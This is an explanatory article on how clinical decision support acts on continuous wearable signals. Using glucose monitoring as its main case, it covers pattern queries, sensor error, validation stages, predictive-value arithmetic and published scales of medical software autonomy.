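# Autonomy levels in clinical decision support that monitors continuous wearable data

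## How a wearable signal becomes a clinical action

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations for a decision about care. People use the term loosely. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeats an older list that includes computerized alerts and reminders, order sets, and diagnostic tools. Some CDS uses data from wearable sensors.

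Wearable sensors sit in wristbands, rings, skin patches and clothing, and produce a *continuous wearable signal*, a stream of repeated body measurements such as heart rhythm, glucose or oxygen saturation. *Wearable Technologies* (2026), a review for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides the products by the manufacturer's intended use. FDA oversees medical devices, which are intended for diagnosis or treatment, but does not review wellness devices, which are intended to support a healthy life. The signal is not always strictly continuous, since most wellness devices sample only now and then to save resources for their other functions.

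Software can search the signal for a defined pattern, and a match may lead to a clinical action. A system's *autonomy level* is how far it goes from signal to action before a person must decide. Each function has its own level, so a single app might silence a pump by itself but only suggest a change of dose.

### The glucose case

For example, a person with diabetes may take insulin, which lowers blood glucose, and wear a glucose sensor. Too much insulin relative to food or exercise causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizure or coma. Software therefore checks the sensor readings for glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) lasting at least 15 minutes. This check is a *pattern query*, an explicit, repeatable test of whether and when a defined pattern occurred in a signal.

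*International Consensus on Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (Danne, Nimri and colleagues, 2017), written by an expert panel, sets 70 mg/dL as an alert level, at which the person may be at risk and should work to limit the time spent there. Glucose below 54 mg/dL is clinically significant and needs immediate attention. Severe hypoglycemia means the person's thinking is so impaired that somebody else has to help, and it has no glucose threshold. A detection at 70 is therefore an early warning, and most detections are not emergencies. The panel wrote its 15-minute rule for counting episodes in clinical studies. Using the rule as a live trigger would filter out brief dips but add a 15-minute wait.

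### From sensor to checked result

*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) traces care systems through sensing, inference, decision and actuation, with governance (oversight, override, audit) as a fifth element. For glucose, it helps to divide this chain into slightly smaller steps.

The signal starts at the sensor, a small electrochemical probe under the skin of the arm or abdomen that measures glucose in the interstitial fluid (the fluid between cells) rather than in the blood. Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into this fluid. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at 5 to 15 minutes, with larger discrepancies when glucose is changing fast. Some drugs also disturb the sensor's chemistry. Hydroxyurea, for instance, produces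 falsely high readings on some sensors, which could hide a real low. Once someone has inserted the sensor, it takes measurements without human help, though a typical one lasts only 10 to 14 days.

Software then turns the raw electrical response into a cleaned series of glucose values. It can use the direction and speed of change to improve the estimate of the trend. However, Colobatiu and colleagues note that no processing removes the delay between blood and interstitial fluid. This step is fully automatic, and the wearer never sees it.

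The query runs on the cleaned values. Suppose readings arrive every five minutes and, starting at 3:00 a.m., they are 74, 69, 66, 64 and 63 mg/dL. At 3:20 the glucose has been below 70 for 15 minutes, and the query returns a detection. Because tissue glucose lags blood glucose, the blood level probably crossed 70 between 2:50 and 3:00, so the detection comes 20 to 30 minutes after the event. Running the query takes no judgment, because all the judgment went into writing it and showing that it works. A query shown to work on stated sensors, in a stated population and for a stated use is a *validated query*.

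Interpretation is harder to hand over to software. The same five glucose readings could come from a real, deepening low, a shallow dip that will correct itself, or a sleeper lying on the sensor. Software can weigh the trend against recent insulin and food if someone has recorded them, but only a person can prick a finger and test the blood. In *From continuous signals to accountable care*, Krieger (2026) calls an alert "a request for attention, not a diagnosis", and wants a deviation judged by its size, its persistence, the quality of the signal and its agreement with other signals. The framework concerns older adults and nobody has yet tested it prospectively, but the quoted point holds for a glucose alarm at any age.

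The next step is to decide whether to eat sugar, wait, reduce insulin or send for somebody. When software "decides", it usually applies a rule that a manufacturer or clinician set. A person still made the decision, but weeks or years earlier, for all similar nights, and without knowing about this one. According to Krieger, they should by then have settled who receives the alert, how quickly that person should review it, what would confirm or refute it, and what happens next. Krieger considers a wearable system without this response pathway a measurement system, not yet a clinical intervention.

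The hardware determines which actions a system can take. A phone can buzz or place a call. An insulin pump can withhold insulin, but it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered or give the patient sugar by mouth. Automation can therefore handle only part of the treatment for low blood sugar.

The last step is to check the result. Danne and colleagues define an episode as over once readings have stayed at or above 70 mg/dL for 15 minutes, which software can detect. But this check uses the same sensor that detected the episode. If the sensor was wrong at 3:20, it may be wrong in the same way at 3:40, and only an independent measurement such as a finger-prick would reveal the error.

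### Four responses to one detection

At 3:20 a.m. the query has fired. What follows depends on what the designers connected to it.

| Response | What the software does alone | If nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Buzz on the phone | Notifies the wearer | The low goes untreated |
| Recommendation to a clinician | Proposes a change, such as less insulin overnight | The prescription stays as it was |
| Cancellable call for help | Announces a call, waits, then places it | The call goes through |
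| Automatic cut in insulin | Reduces or suspends delivery within set limits | Delivery stays low until the readings recover |

The sensor, the query and the detection are identical in every row, but the responses differ in the right-hand column. The buzz and the recommendation come from *advisory systems*, which notify, recommend or prepare, and the action happens only if a person carries it out or approves it. With the call and the insulin cut, the system goes ahead if no one acts.

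A false detection does the least harm when it only makes a device buzz, but it still does some. *Accuracy and Safety of the 15-Day CareSens Air Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* reports a trial of one commercial sensor in which reference blood measurements confirmed 92 of 167 low-glucose alerts at 70 mg/dL within 15 minutes. The share of alerts that were true, 55 percent, is the *positive predictive value* (PPV). A false alert can wake the wearer and perhaps lead them to eat sugar they did not need. The number of alerts, true and false, that a person must handle in a given time is their *alert burden*, and people under a heavy burden may stop responding.

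A recommendation allows a slower response, so a clinician who reviews several nights of low glucose readings on Monday morning has time to ask how the patient sleeps. But the clinician may also accept the recommendation without enough checking, a tendency known as *automation bias*, and reduce a correct dose when the readings were falsely low because the patient had been lying on the arm with the sensor.

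The cancellable call is an *action unless stopped*, meaning the system announces it and carries it out if nobody cancels within a set time. For example, the phone might sound an alarm for sixty seconds and then ring a relative. A person with severe hypoglycemia cannot be relied on to press a button, so a system that waited for confirmation would fail the people who most need the call. The weakness of this design is that a failure to cancel does not confirm an emergency. The person may have lost consciousness, or may be healthy and asleep, with a falsely low reading caused by lying on the sensor.

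Cutting insulin is an example of *closed-loop action*, in which the system adjusts treatment based on its own measurements, within set limits and without approval for each change. According to GAO, glucose monitors and insulin pumps already on the market can together measure glucose and adjust the dose, but only within a range the patient's clinician has set. The clinicians and medical associations GAO interviewed therefore do not consider these systems fully autonomous.

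In a hybrid closed-loop system, a falsely low glucose reading can change how much insulin a patient receives. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle in Pediatric Hybrid Closed-Loop*, followed a 10-year-old boy using such a system for two weeks. Pressure on the sensor produced low readings, the system cut or suspended insulin, and his glucose often rebounded too high once the pressure was gone. Caregivers had to step in on 12 of 14 nights and gave 18 manual correction doses over the two weeks. Even so, his glucose was more stable overall. This is one child, chosen as an illustrative case, so the study shows the mechanism but not how often the cycle occurs. A *fallback*, the safer mode a system enters when its data, device or confidence fails, might not have helped much, because a false low looks like a valid reading and is harder to notice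 than a missing signal.

Sensor errors can cause harm even when a person decides how to act on the readings. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* covers certain Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that gave readings lower than the true glucose. FDA warns that people who trust these readings may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault.

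Most published systems stop at the advisory stage. Of the 93 that Ragusa and colleagues examined, 67 analyze, alert or recommend and leave the action to humans, including all four that had reached sustained real-world use. They searched for work on remote monitoring, assisted living and care robots, which probably explains why insulin pumps, the obvious counterexample, are missing from the mature systems. Their count therefore represents that research field better than it represents the devices patients wear.

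### What continuous monitoring changes

Software that reads a chest scan works under different conditions from the glucose query. Someone ordered the scan for a reason, the patient held still, the software ran once, and a trained reader was waiting for the output. FDA's guidance on decision support draws a similar distinction, which has legal consequences. It treats repeated glucose measurements over time as a "pattern", but generally not a vital sign taken at a clinic visit.

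The most obvious difference is how often the query runs. The sensors in *Gender differences in hypoglycaemia in type 1 and insulin-treated type 2 diabetes* took a reading every five minutes. For one person, a query that runs on each new reading runs 288 times a day, or about 2,000 times a week. If one run in a thousand produced a false detection, that person would get about two a week.

True detections are frequent too. Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2*, analyzed sensor data from 599 people with insulin-treated diabetes who had each had at least one low in the month before enrolling. The 15-minute query found about five episodes a week, and a 20-minute query found a little over four. The paper also cites earlier work in which up to 65 percent of episodes had no symptoms. The best argument for monitoring is that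 the sensor picks up lows the wearer cannot feel. For the same reason, feeling fine is poor evidence that an alarm is false.

A query at home also runs on data from people who exercise, sleep and roll over. *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them* describes a 2013 study in which readings from some glucose sensors differed from the median by more than 25 mg/dL when people lay on them, enough to make a safe 90 appear as 65. In *Supporting the Management of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus With Comprehensive Self-Tracking*, alarms from false lows of this sort woke eight of ten pregnant participants. To silence the alarm, they had to turn off the device that collected the data, so they lost some readings.

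Wearable sensors can measure continuously, but often nobody is watching the readings. Some sensors don't display readings until the wearer scans them. Danne and colleagues (2017) distinguished these from real-time glucose sensors, which are the only ones that can warn a user whose glucose is falling. At night, when the clinician is at home and the patient is asleep, the system does what its designers decided in advance.

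### Software autonomy and patient autonomy

The autonomy of software concerns who may start an action, which is narrower than autonomy in medical ethics, where the word means a patient's right and ability to make informed choices about their own care. Ragusa and colleagues use the related word "agency" in a similarly practical sense, to mean a system's demonstrated authority to select, prepare, trigger or execute an action in care. They don't call a system agentic merely because it uses machine learning. The glucose query consists of a threshold and a timer, but if it is connected to a pump, it has more autonomy than a complex neural network that only writes reports.

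In product descriptions, "autonomous" can refer to sending data without implying any authority over treatment. For example, FDA's recall notice describes the Libre 3 systems as intended to "autonomously communicate" with connected devices, while the user manually controls therapy.

Giving the software more autonomy can increase or reduce the patient's own. A patient who understands their insulin pump, chose it and can switch it off may gain a great deal of freedom by letting it cut insulin overnight. But patients lose some control over their own affairs if their family, without asking them, sets their phone to call a daughter after every unanswered alarm, even though the software only places a call.

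## Defining a pattern query and proving that it works

Two programmers can read "below 70 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes" differently, so before anyone can test the glucose query, somebody has to write it in a form that gives the same answer every time.

### Writing the query down

Engineers often write such conditions in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a notation for statements about how a signal behaves over time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, set out its grammar. STL starts from simple comparisons, such as glucose (g) being at least 70, and combines them using "not", "and" and operators for time. The operator F ("eventually") requires a condition to hold at some step in a window, and G ("always") requires it at every step. With readings every five minutes, 15 minutes is three steps, so the glucose query becomes:

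G[0,3] (g < 70)

The query is true at a given reading if that reading and the next three are all below 70, so a single low reading is not enough. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) gives a stricter rule, that glucose should always be between 70 and 180, which a single reading of 69 violates.

A program can run the same query with a counter. The counter goes up by one for each reading below 70 and returns to zero at any reading of 70 or more. The program reports a detection when the counter reaches four. On the example readings of 74, 69, 66, 64 and 63, the counter goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the program reports a detection at 3:20 a.m.

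The rule needs four readings because 15 minutes pass between the first and the fourth. But a programmer could also let each reading stand for five minutes, so that three readings are enough and the alarm comes at 3:15. Chen and colleagues count this way when they add up time below a threshold. Both versions are defensible, but two products with a "15-minute rule" could then differ by five minutes, and a validation study of one would not quite cover the other. The definition also has to state when an episode ends, because otherwise the program reports the same low again with every new reading.

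A query for unbroken runs misses some patterns. Six separate ten-minute dips in one night add up to an hour below 70, but the glucose query returns nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary STL cannot express total time, and they add an operator for it. One of their formulas requires glucose to be below 70 for less than 4 percent of a day, or about 58 minutes. They ran it on simulated patients, which shows that software can evaluate the formula as readings arrive. A simulation can't establish whether the 58-minute limit helps patients clinically.

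### Biased and missing readings

STL can also report by how much a condition holds or fails, a number called its *robustness*. For one reading, robustness is 70 minus the glucose value. For the whole window, it is the smallest of these differences.

| Time | Reading (mg/dL) | Margin below 70 | Actual glucose if the sensor reads 10 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | 69 | 1 | 79 |
| 3:10 | 66 | 4 | 76 |
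| 3:15 | 64 | 6 | 74 |
| 3:20 | 63 | 7 | 73 |

This detection holds by only 1 mg/dL, the smallest margin. If the sensor reads 10 mg/dL low, the actual values are those in the last column, the true margin is −9, and there was no low. A constant error shifts the margin by the size of the error, so on this sensor a query written for 70 tests for 80. The same error would give earlier warning of a real fall. An error in the other direction is more dangerous, because a sensor that reads 10 mg/dL high produces no detection until the actual glucose is below 60.

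The designers could require all four readings to be below 60, which would protect against false alarms from the sensor that reads low. But with an accurate sensor, the stricter query would miss every low that stays between 60 and 70, including this one.

Now suppose the sensor is accurate but the 3:15 reading never arrives. Nzomo and Moodley (2023), in *Semantic Web technologies in sensor-based personal health monitoring systems*, list missing data among the causes of uncertainty in such systems, and here we can calculate the uncertainty exactly. If the sensor can report anything from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the margin for the window is between −330 and 1, so the query could be true or false. If the 3:10 reading had been 72, the query would be false whatever the missing value was. Chen and colleagues use intervals like these for readings that have not arrived yet, and the arithmetic is the same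 for a reading that never arrives. A missing reading therefore matters when all the other readings in the window are low, which is when the wearer most needs an answer.

Designers have to choose how the software handles the gap. If a gap resets the counter, counting restarts at 3:20 and the earliest detection is at 3:35, which is 15 minutes late. If the software draws a straight line between the neighboring readings, it fills in 64.5 and detects the low on time, but it uses a value that nobody measured. It can also return "unknown" and enter a fallback, such as an alarm for signal loss. Gap handling belongs in the query's definition because it changes which lows the query finds.

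### Other ways to define a pattern

A fixed threshold suits glucose because the danger depends mostly on the level itself. Anyone can read the rule and check whether the software applied it correctly.

Other signals, such as heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats), differ too much between people for one threshold to work for everybody. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) flags a night when variability falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the wearer's average for the past 30 days. The wearer in that study had a baseline of 42 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 8, so the cut-off was 30, and a night at 28 triggered the rule. For somebody else, 28 might be normal. But if variability declines slowly over a year, the rolling average declines too, and the rule may never fire.

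Clinical guidelines often describe sequences of events, which a threshold on one signal cannot capture. In *COMPOSE*, Urovi, Jimenez del Toro and colleagues (2017) wrote temporal patterns in the Event Calculus, a logic of events and the facts they start or end, and used them to combine guidelines related to metabolic syndrome (a cluster of conditions linked to obesity). They tested the patterns against a gold standard, with data from 20 people who wore sensors for four days. This is a reasonable test of whether the software interprets the data correctly, but four days is far too short to show which of the 20 would become ill.

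Brugués, Bromuri and colleagues use the same logic in *Processing Diabetes Mellitus Composite Events in MAGPIE*. One rule looks for glucose of 3.8 mmol/L or less (about 68 mg/dL) followed within six hours by 8 mmol/L or more (about 144 mg/dL), a rebound that they label brittle diabetes. Over about six weeks of data from 21 patients, the rule fired twice, both times for the same person. But the patients measured glucose with a home meter, six times on Mondays and once on other mornings. A six-hour rebound was therefore nearly impossible to detect on six days of the week, and the low count is weak evidence of how often rebounds happened. Another rule looked for two high blood pressure readings within a week, and it fired 86 times for one patient in 42 days. They take the results to show that the system finds the patterns doctors define, which it does, but nobody checked whether the 86 detections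 were worth a doctor's time.

A learned detector finds the pattern in labeled recordings, so nobody has to write it down. It can be much more accurate than a fixed rule, as Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *VitalAgent* for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They divided 90 hours of recordings from 69 people into ten-second windows. A fixed rule based on the intervals between heartbeats correctly classified 78.8 percent of the windows with fibrillation and 81.8 percent of those without. A pretrained neural network correctly classified 99.8 percent and 86.6 percent, respectively.

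However, those figures are for single windows, not for the alerts a patient receives. The system sent an alert only after three positive windows in a row, and it limited repeated alerts. Under these rules, the neural network's alerts missed 74 percent of the 47 episodes of fibrillation, while those of the cruder fixed rule missed 49 percent. But the network produced about one unmatched alert every five hours, compared with four every hour for the fixed rule. About 70 percent of episodes met the network's three-window condition, so the limit on repeated alerts probably accounts for many of the misses. Validation therefore needs to cover the whole query, including the rules for confirming and suppressing alerts, because a detector's accuracy on single windows can be a very poor guide to the accuracy of its alerts.

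VitalAgent also puts a language model on top of 29 fixed software tools. The model chooses which tools to run but never handles the raw signal. The system correctly answered 86 percent of questions about a single window, such as the current heart rate, and 56 percent of questions that span many windows. For alerts, the model judged urgency, but it could not change whether a window counted as fibrillation or suppress an event that met the fixed criteria. Adding the model's judgment to a combination of the network and the fixed rule cut missed episodes from 74 to 68 percent and raised unmatched alerts from 3.4 to 3.9 an hour, which Zhu and colleagues call "no clear net benefit". They tested one inexpensive language model, so a stronger one might do better. Whichever model is used, the fixed tools give the same detection for the same signal, so a validation study has something stable to test.

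### Why a discovered pattern is not yet validated

Software can also search a signal for anything unusual, without a predefined pattern. *HeartInsightify* (Dharangutte, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this with six years of heart rate data from two Fitbit wearers. The software grouped similar stretches of data and flagged days that fitted no group. One wearer then labeled the flagged days from 2021 from memory. Some fell in the week of a Covid infection, and others got labels such as "very sedentary" or a change in workout time.

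The researchers tried two ways of representing the data. The first flagged 12 of the 16 Covid days and 6 of the 17 days of recovery after illness. The second flagged 2 of the Covid days and 12 of the recovery days. With one representation, 14 of the 45 flagged days were false positives, and with the other, 21 of 53 were.

Which representation works depends on whether the target is infection or recovery. The wearer supplied those categories after seeing which days the software had picked, and knowing that the software had found a day odd makes it easier to remember a reason for it. Reporting only the 12 out of 16 also means choosing the better of two methods using the data that it is supposed to explain.

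The study is presented as exploratory, so none of this is a criticism of it. To turn the finding into a validated query, researchers would have to commit to one representation and one cut-off, define the target in advance (a positive Covid test, for example), and run the query on new people whose test results come from a source other than their memory of flagged days.

### The stages of validation

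*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three stages that need different tests and often different organizations.

*Verification* means checking whether the sensor captures the physical signal correctly. The hardware manufacturer does this on a bench, against a known reference and with pass marks set beforehand. Engineers can test a motion sensor on a table that shakes at a known acceleration, and could test a glucose sensor in solutions of known concentration. They compare repeated readings from one sensor and readings from many sensors, since a single good unit proves little about the batch.

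*Analytical validation* tests, in people, the algorithm that turns sensor output into a body measurement. The company that wrote the algorithm usually does this. For the glucose query, investigators would draw blood frequently and check whether detections coincide with blood glucose below 70. The CareSens trial is evidence of this kind.

*Clinical validation* tests whether the result identifies a meaningful condition in the intended users and setting. Investigators generally need participants with and without the condition. A query for dangerously low glucose at night would have to be tested on people asleep at home, including some who roll onto the sensor, because good results in volunteers sitting in a clinic wouldn't show that it works during sleep at home.

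The Digital Medicine Society has since extended the framework to V3+, which adds usability validation. *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* describes V3+ as the international standard for sensor-based health technologies. A query can pass every stage and still not be worth using. Goldsack and colleagues treat *clinical utility*, whether using the technology improves health or informs care, as separate from validation.

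Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A practical guide for selecting continuous monitoring wearable devices for community-dwelling adults*, suggest that measurement error should be smaller than the smallest change that matters to the patient. For yes-or-no results, they look for more than 80 percent on measures such as sensitivity (the share of true events that a test detects), specificity (the share of non-events that it does not flag) and PPV. The CareSens alerts, with a PPV of 55 percent, would not meet that threshold.

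Some of this work has to be repeated when the sensor, the population or the use changes. Goldsack and colleagues want every step from sensor to result verified before anyone validates the result in a given population. *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures* counts an existing measure as novel when somebody applies it in a new population, environment or context of use. For the glucose query, these principles lead to roughly the following.

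| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New sensor model or a new place on the body | Verification and analytical validation, then clinical validation unless old and new sensors give matching detections in the same people |
| New firmware or signal processing | Verification of the changed step and a replay of stored raw signals through both versions, then analytical validation if the output differs |
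| New population, such as pregnant women or children | Analytical and clinical validation, plus usability |
| New response, such as a pump in place of a phone alarm | Clinical validation for the new use, even though the query itself is the same |

Firmware updates are the easiest change to overlook because they can arrive overnight and alter every reading slightly. Lu and colleagues therefore prefer devices that let the researcher or clinician control updates affecting raw data. The team can replay old signals only if they were stored in raw form, so it has to arrange that storage before the first update.

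### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Suppose a query has passed all these stages with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, both well above the 80 percent mark. It detects a rare event that occurs once per 1,000 person-days (a person-day is one person wearing the sensor for one day), and 10,000 people use it.

On an average day, 10 of the 10,000 people monitored have a true event. The query detects 95 percent of these events, or 9.5. It also produces false alerts for 1 percent of the other 9,990 people, or 99.9. That makes about 109 alerts a day, of which 9.5 are true, so the PPV is about 9 percent. The query also misses one true event every two days on average.

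In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and r the share of person-days with an event:

PPV = s·r / (s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

When events are rare, r is tiny and the false-alert term dominates. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent leaves the PPV at about 9 percent, but raising the specificity from 99 to 99.9 percent brings it to 49 percent. To reach a PPV of 80 percent, the query would need a specificity of about 99.98 percent.

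The PPV also depends on how often the people wearing the sensor have true events. Among people who have one on one day in ten, the same query would have a PPV of 91 percent. A company that validates a query in high-risk patients and then sells it to the general public can therefore report a PPV that is accurate for those patients but too high for almost all of its customers.

The unit behind a specificity is also important to check, and here it is the person-day. If the 1 percent false-positive rate applied to each five-minute reading instead, the 10,000 wearers would get around 28,800 false detections a day.

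### When a detection justifies an action

A query that is wrong ten times out of eleven may still be useful, depending on what the system does with a detection.

Let p be the probability that a detection is true. Let B be the benefit of acting when action is needed, and H the harm of acting when it isn't, both measured in the same units and compared with doing nothing. Acting on a detection then brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)H. It is better than doing nothing when:

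pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, and so:

p > H/(H + B)

This is the *action threshold*. It depends only on the consequences of the action, while the sensor and the algorithm determine p.

For the rare-event query, p is about 9 percent. A wrong notification does little harm, so this example uses the invented values H = 1 and B = 100. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1 percent, which is well below p. Over a day, the 9.5 true alerts bring 950 units of benefit and the 99.9 false ones cause about 100 units of harm.

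If the same query triggers treatment automatically, a false positive can do real damage because somebody receives a drug they don't need. We therefore raise H to 50 and keep B at 100. The threshold becomes 50/150, or 33 percent, far above the query's positive predictive value of 9 percent. The daily benefit is still 950, but the harm is now almost 5,000. With these values, the same accuracy is enough to justify a notification but not treatment. To justify treatment, the specificity would have to exceed about 99.8 percent.

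The formula simplifies practice. It treats each false alert as equally harmful, but the hundredth may do more harm than the first if the wearer has stopped paying attention. H and B are judgments, and patients will disagree about them. B may also be larger for an automatic treatment than for a notification, because the treatment works when nobody is awake, and a larger B lowers the threshold. Even so, designers who write the numbers down have to state how much harm they will accept for each person they help, which they can avoid if they report only accuracy. Clearing the threshold is only a minimum, because the evidence for giving a system more autonomy has to cover much more than one probability.

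### Asking a question first

When p is below the threshold, the system can gather more evidence before it acts. In the example above, the odds that a detection is true are about 1 to 10.5, and treatment requires odds of at least 1 to 2. A further test would justify treatment if its result were a little over five times as likely in a true event as in a false alarm.

Project Hermes applies this idea to migraine. It sits between a detector and the user, and takes the detector's output as a starting probability. Above 0.70 it alerts the user, below 0.20 it suppresses the signal, and in between it asks up to five questions about symptoms. If the probability is still between those thresholds after five questions, Hermes suppresses the signal, though Chakraborty would send an unresolved heart warning to a clinician. Medical experts compile the list of questions and their weights, and a language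 model only rewords the questions.

On one morning in the pilot, the starting probability was 0.45. The user reported no visual disturbance, which halved the odds and brought the probability down to 0.29. She then said that light was bothering her, an answer Hermes treats as 3.2 times as likely before a migraine as otherwise, and the probability rose to 0.57. Her report of mild throbbing on one side of her head raised it to 0.84, and Hermes issued the alert. She logged the start of the migraine about an hour and 40 minutes later.

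The alert threshold has the same form as H/(H + B). Based on user interviews, Chakraborty gave a false alert a weight of 5 and a missed warning a weight of 3, which gives a threshold of 5/8, or 0.63, and then rounded it up to 0.70 for caution. Treating a false alert as worse than a missed warning may be sensible for migraine, but for severe hypoglycemia a missed warning would surely be worse, so the same threshold should not be reused when the software is applied to another condition.

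The pilot followed one 34-year-old woman for 60 days. She wore a wrist tracker and kept a migraine diary, which served as the reference. A deliberately crude detector flagged 47 signals, of which 18 were migraines and 29 were false. After questioning her, Hermes alerted for 16 of the 18 and 2 of the 29, so the PPV rose from 38 to 89 percent. She answered 78 percent of the questions, with an average of 3.2 per signal. Making the detector stricter, without questions, gave a PPV of 75 percent but caught only 12 of the 18 migraines.

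These results are promising but weak. The study covered one condition and one participant, who answered the questions, received the alerts and recorded the outcomes in a diary with no independent check. The diary counted a migraine as started only once the pain reached 3 out of 10, so when she reported throbbing, Hermes was partly confirming an attack that had already begun. The paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract gives a 34 percent reduction in the false positive rate, but a fall from 29 false alerts to 2 is a 93 percent reduction.

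One of the two missed migraines is especially relevant to the glucose query. The detector fired at 11:45 p.m., but the woman fell asleep after answering one of three questions, and the attack began at 6:30 the next morning. Hermes missed it because it waits for an answer, and any system that does so fails when the user is asleep.

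## Classifying how autonomous a system is

Hermes acts only after its user answers, while a self-adjusting insulin pump changes insulin delivery without waiting for a response. Researchers and professional bodies have published scales that name or number these levels of autonomy. The scales have different purposes and classify systems by different variables, so the same device can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

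### Who decides and who is watching

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described one of the oldest scales in their work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels of automation range from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. The middle levels are the most useful for medicine. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it tells the human in advance and acts unless the human stops it. At level 7, it acts and then reports what it did.

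SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). The biggest step is level 3, where drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when the car alerts them to.

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 divides the autonomy of medical electrical equipment into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A child's insulin pump, for example, might generate, select and execute a dose change by itself and leave part of the monitoring to a parent. Surgical roboticists simplified this into a single scale from 0 to 5, which is easier to quote, but readers can't tell from the number which functions the machine performs.

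Danielle Bitterman and colleagues (2020) adapted the levels of driving automation to medical AI. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. According to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, they wanted a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. In their model, risk depends on who monitors and responds to medical events, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow the intended setting and population are. Under conditional automation, a clinician still serves as backup. A fully automated system would work in any medical setting, which they thought unlikely to be safe in the near term.

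*When Doctors and AI Interact* raises the objection that autonomy is hard to define for software that depends so heavily on the people who wrote its instructions. An insulin pump, for example, works within limits that a clinician set. But the objection applies more to the word "autonomy" than to the scale, which is based on whether someone has to approve a change in insulin, regardless of who set the limits.

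*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) classifies treatment software by who makes the final decision and how closely a human supervises. The paper is for engineers who have to assemble safety evidence.

- Level 0: there is no AI, only standard care.
- Level 1: clinicians can see a recommendation and may ignore it.
- Level 2: the software changes doses while a doctor checks continually.
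- Level 3: nobody has to watch continuously, but the software can call a human when it is unsure.
- Level 4: the software changes doses and no human backup exists.

The human makes the final decision up to Level 2, and the software makes it from Level 3 onward. Festor and colleagues consider Level 4 unrealistic at present and doubt that it is desirable in healthcare.

Level 3 software must be able to detect when its own output may be wrong. An insulin pump that cannot distinguish a false low glucose reading from a real one would have Level 3 independence without fully meeting the requirement that is supposed to make it safe.

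The level also depends on where the software runs. Festor and colleagues put systems that control sedation during surgery at Level 2, because an anesthesiologist sets the target, watches throughout and can take over. Under their table, similar software running in a bedroom at night with nobody watching would be Level 3. However, they also write that software is autonomous only when it is not working to a precise human specification, which fits poorly with the table. By that test, a pump that works toward a target set by a clinician is not very autonomous, even when everyone in the house is asleep. For judging whether a night is safe, the lack of an observer seems more important than who set the target.

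### What the software produces and what it may do

Other scales classify a system by what the software contributes instead of how a human supervises it. Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* describes three classes that David Lyell and colleagues proposed in their analysis of FDA-approved machine-learning devices. An assistive device does work that overlaps with the clinician's, as when both search the same image for breast cancer and the clinician decides what to follow up. An autonomous information device provides information that the clinician relies on without redoing the work, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine's reading of the heart rhythm. An autonomous decision device provides the decision itself. Lyell and colleagues give the example of IDx-DR, which detects eye damage from diabetes so that a general practitioner can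 refer the patient without interpreting the retinal photographs.

These classes are meant to guide training and safe use, and they work well for that because a clinician needs to know which outputs to check. They are less helpful for separating advice from action, because either the device or the clinician may carry out an autonomous decision. A referral suggested on a screen therefore falls into the same class as an automatic change in insulin dose.

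*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what they are allowed to do. An L0 model explains ("What is MRI?") and gives no personal advice. An L1 model restructures information, for instance by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. An L2 model makes recommendations for a patient, and an L3 model can draft an order and queue it for a clinician's signature. The levels are meant to determine which tests a developer must run. The main concern is factual accuracy at L0 and L1, well-calibrated reasoning at L2, and safe use of tools at L3. Each level keeps the risks of the levels below it, so an L3 model can still invent facts. VitalAgent's language model, which judged how urgent a heart alert was, would probably be L2. The scale ends at L3, where a human still reviews each action.

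Ragusa and colleagues classify systems by how tightly they couple decisions to actions. An A0 system only senses, predicts or relays data. An A1 system analyzes, alerts or recommends, and humans keep authority over care. An A2 system proposes, prepares or triggers an action that needs human authorization or supervision, and an A3 system acts within set rules without immediate confirmation. Each system is scored by the highest level it has demonstrated. This is reasonable for mapping a research field, but a product with ten alerts and one automatic call would be rated A3 as a whole, so someone approving it would need a level for each function.

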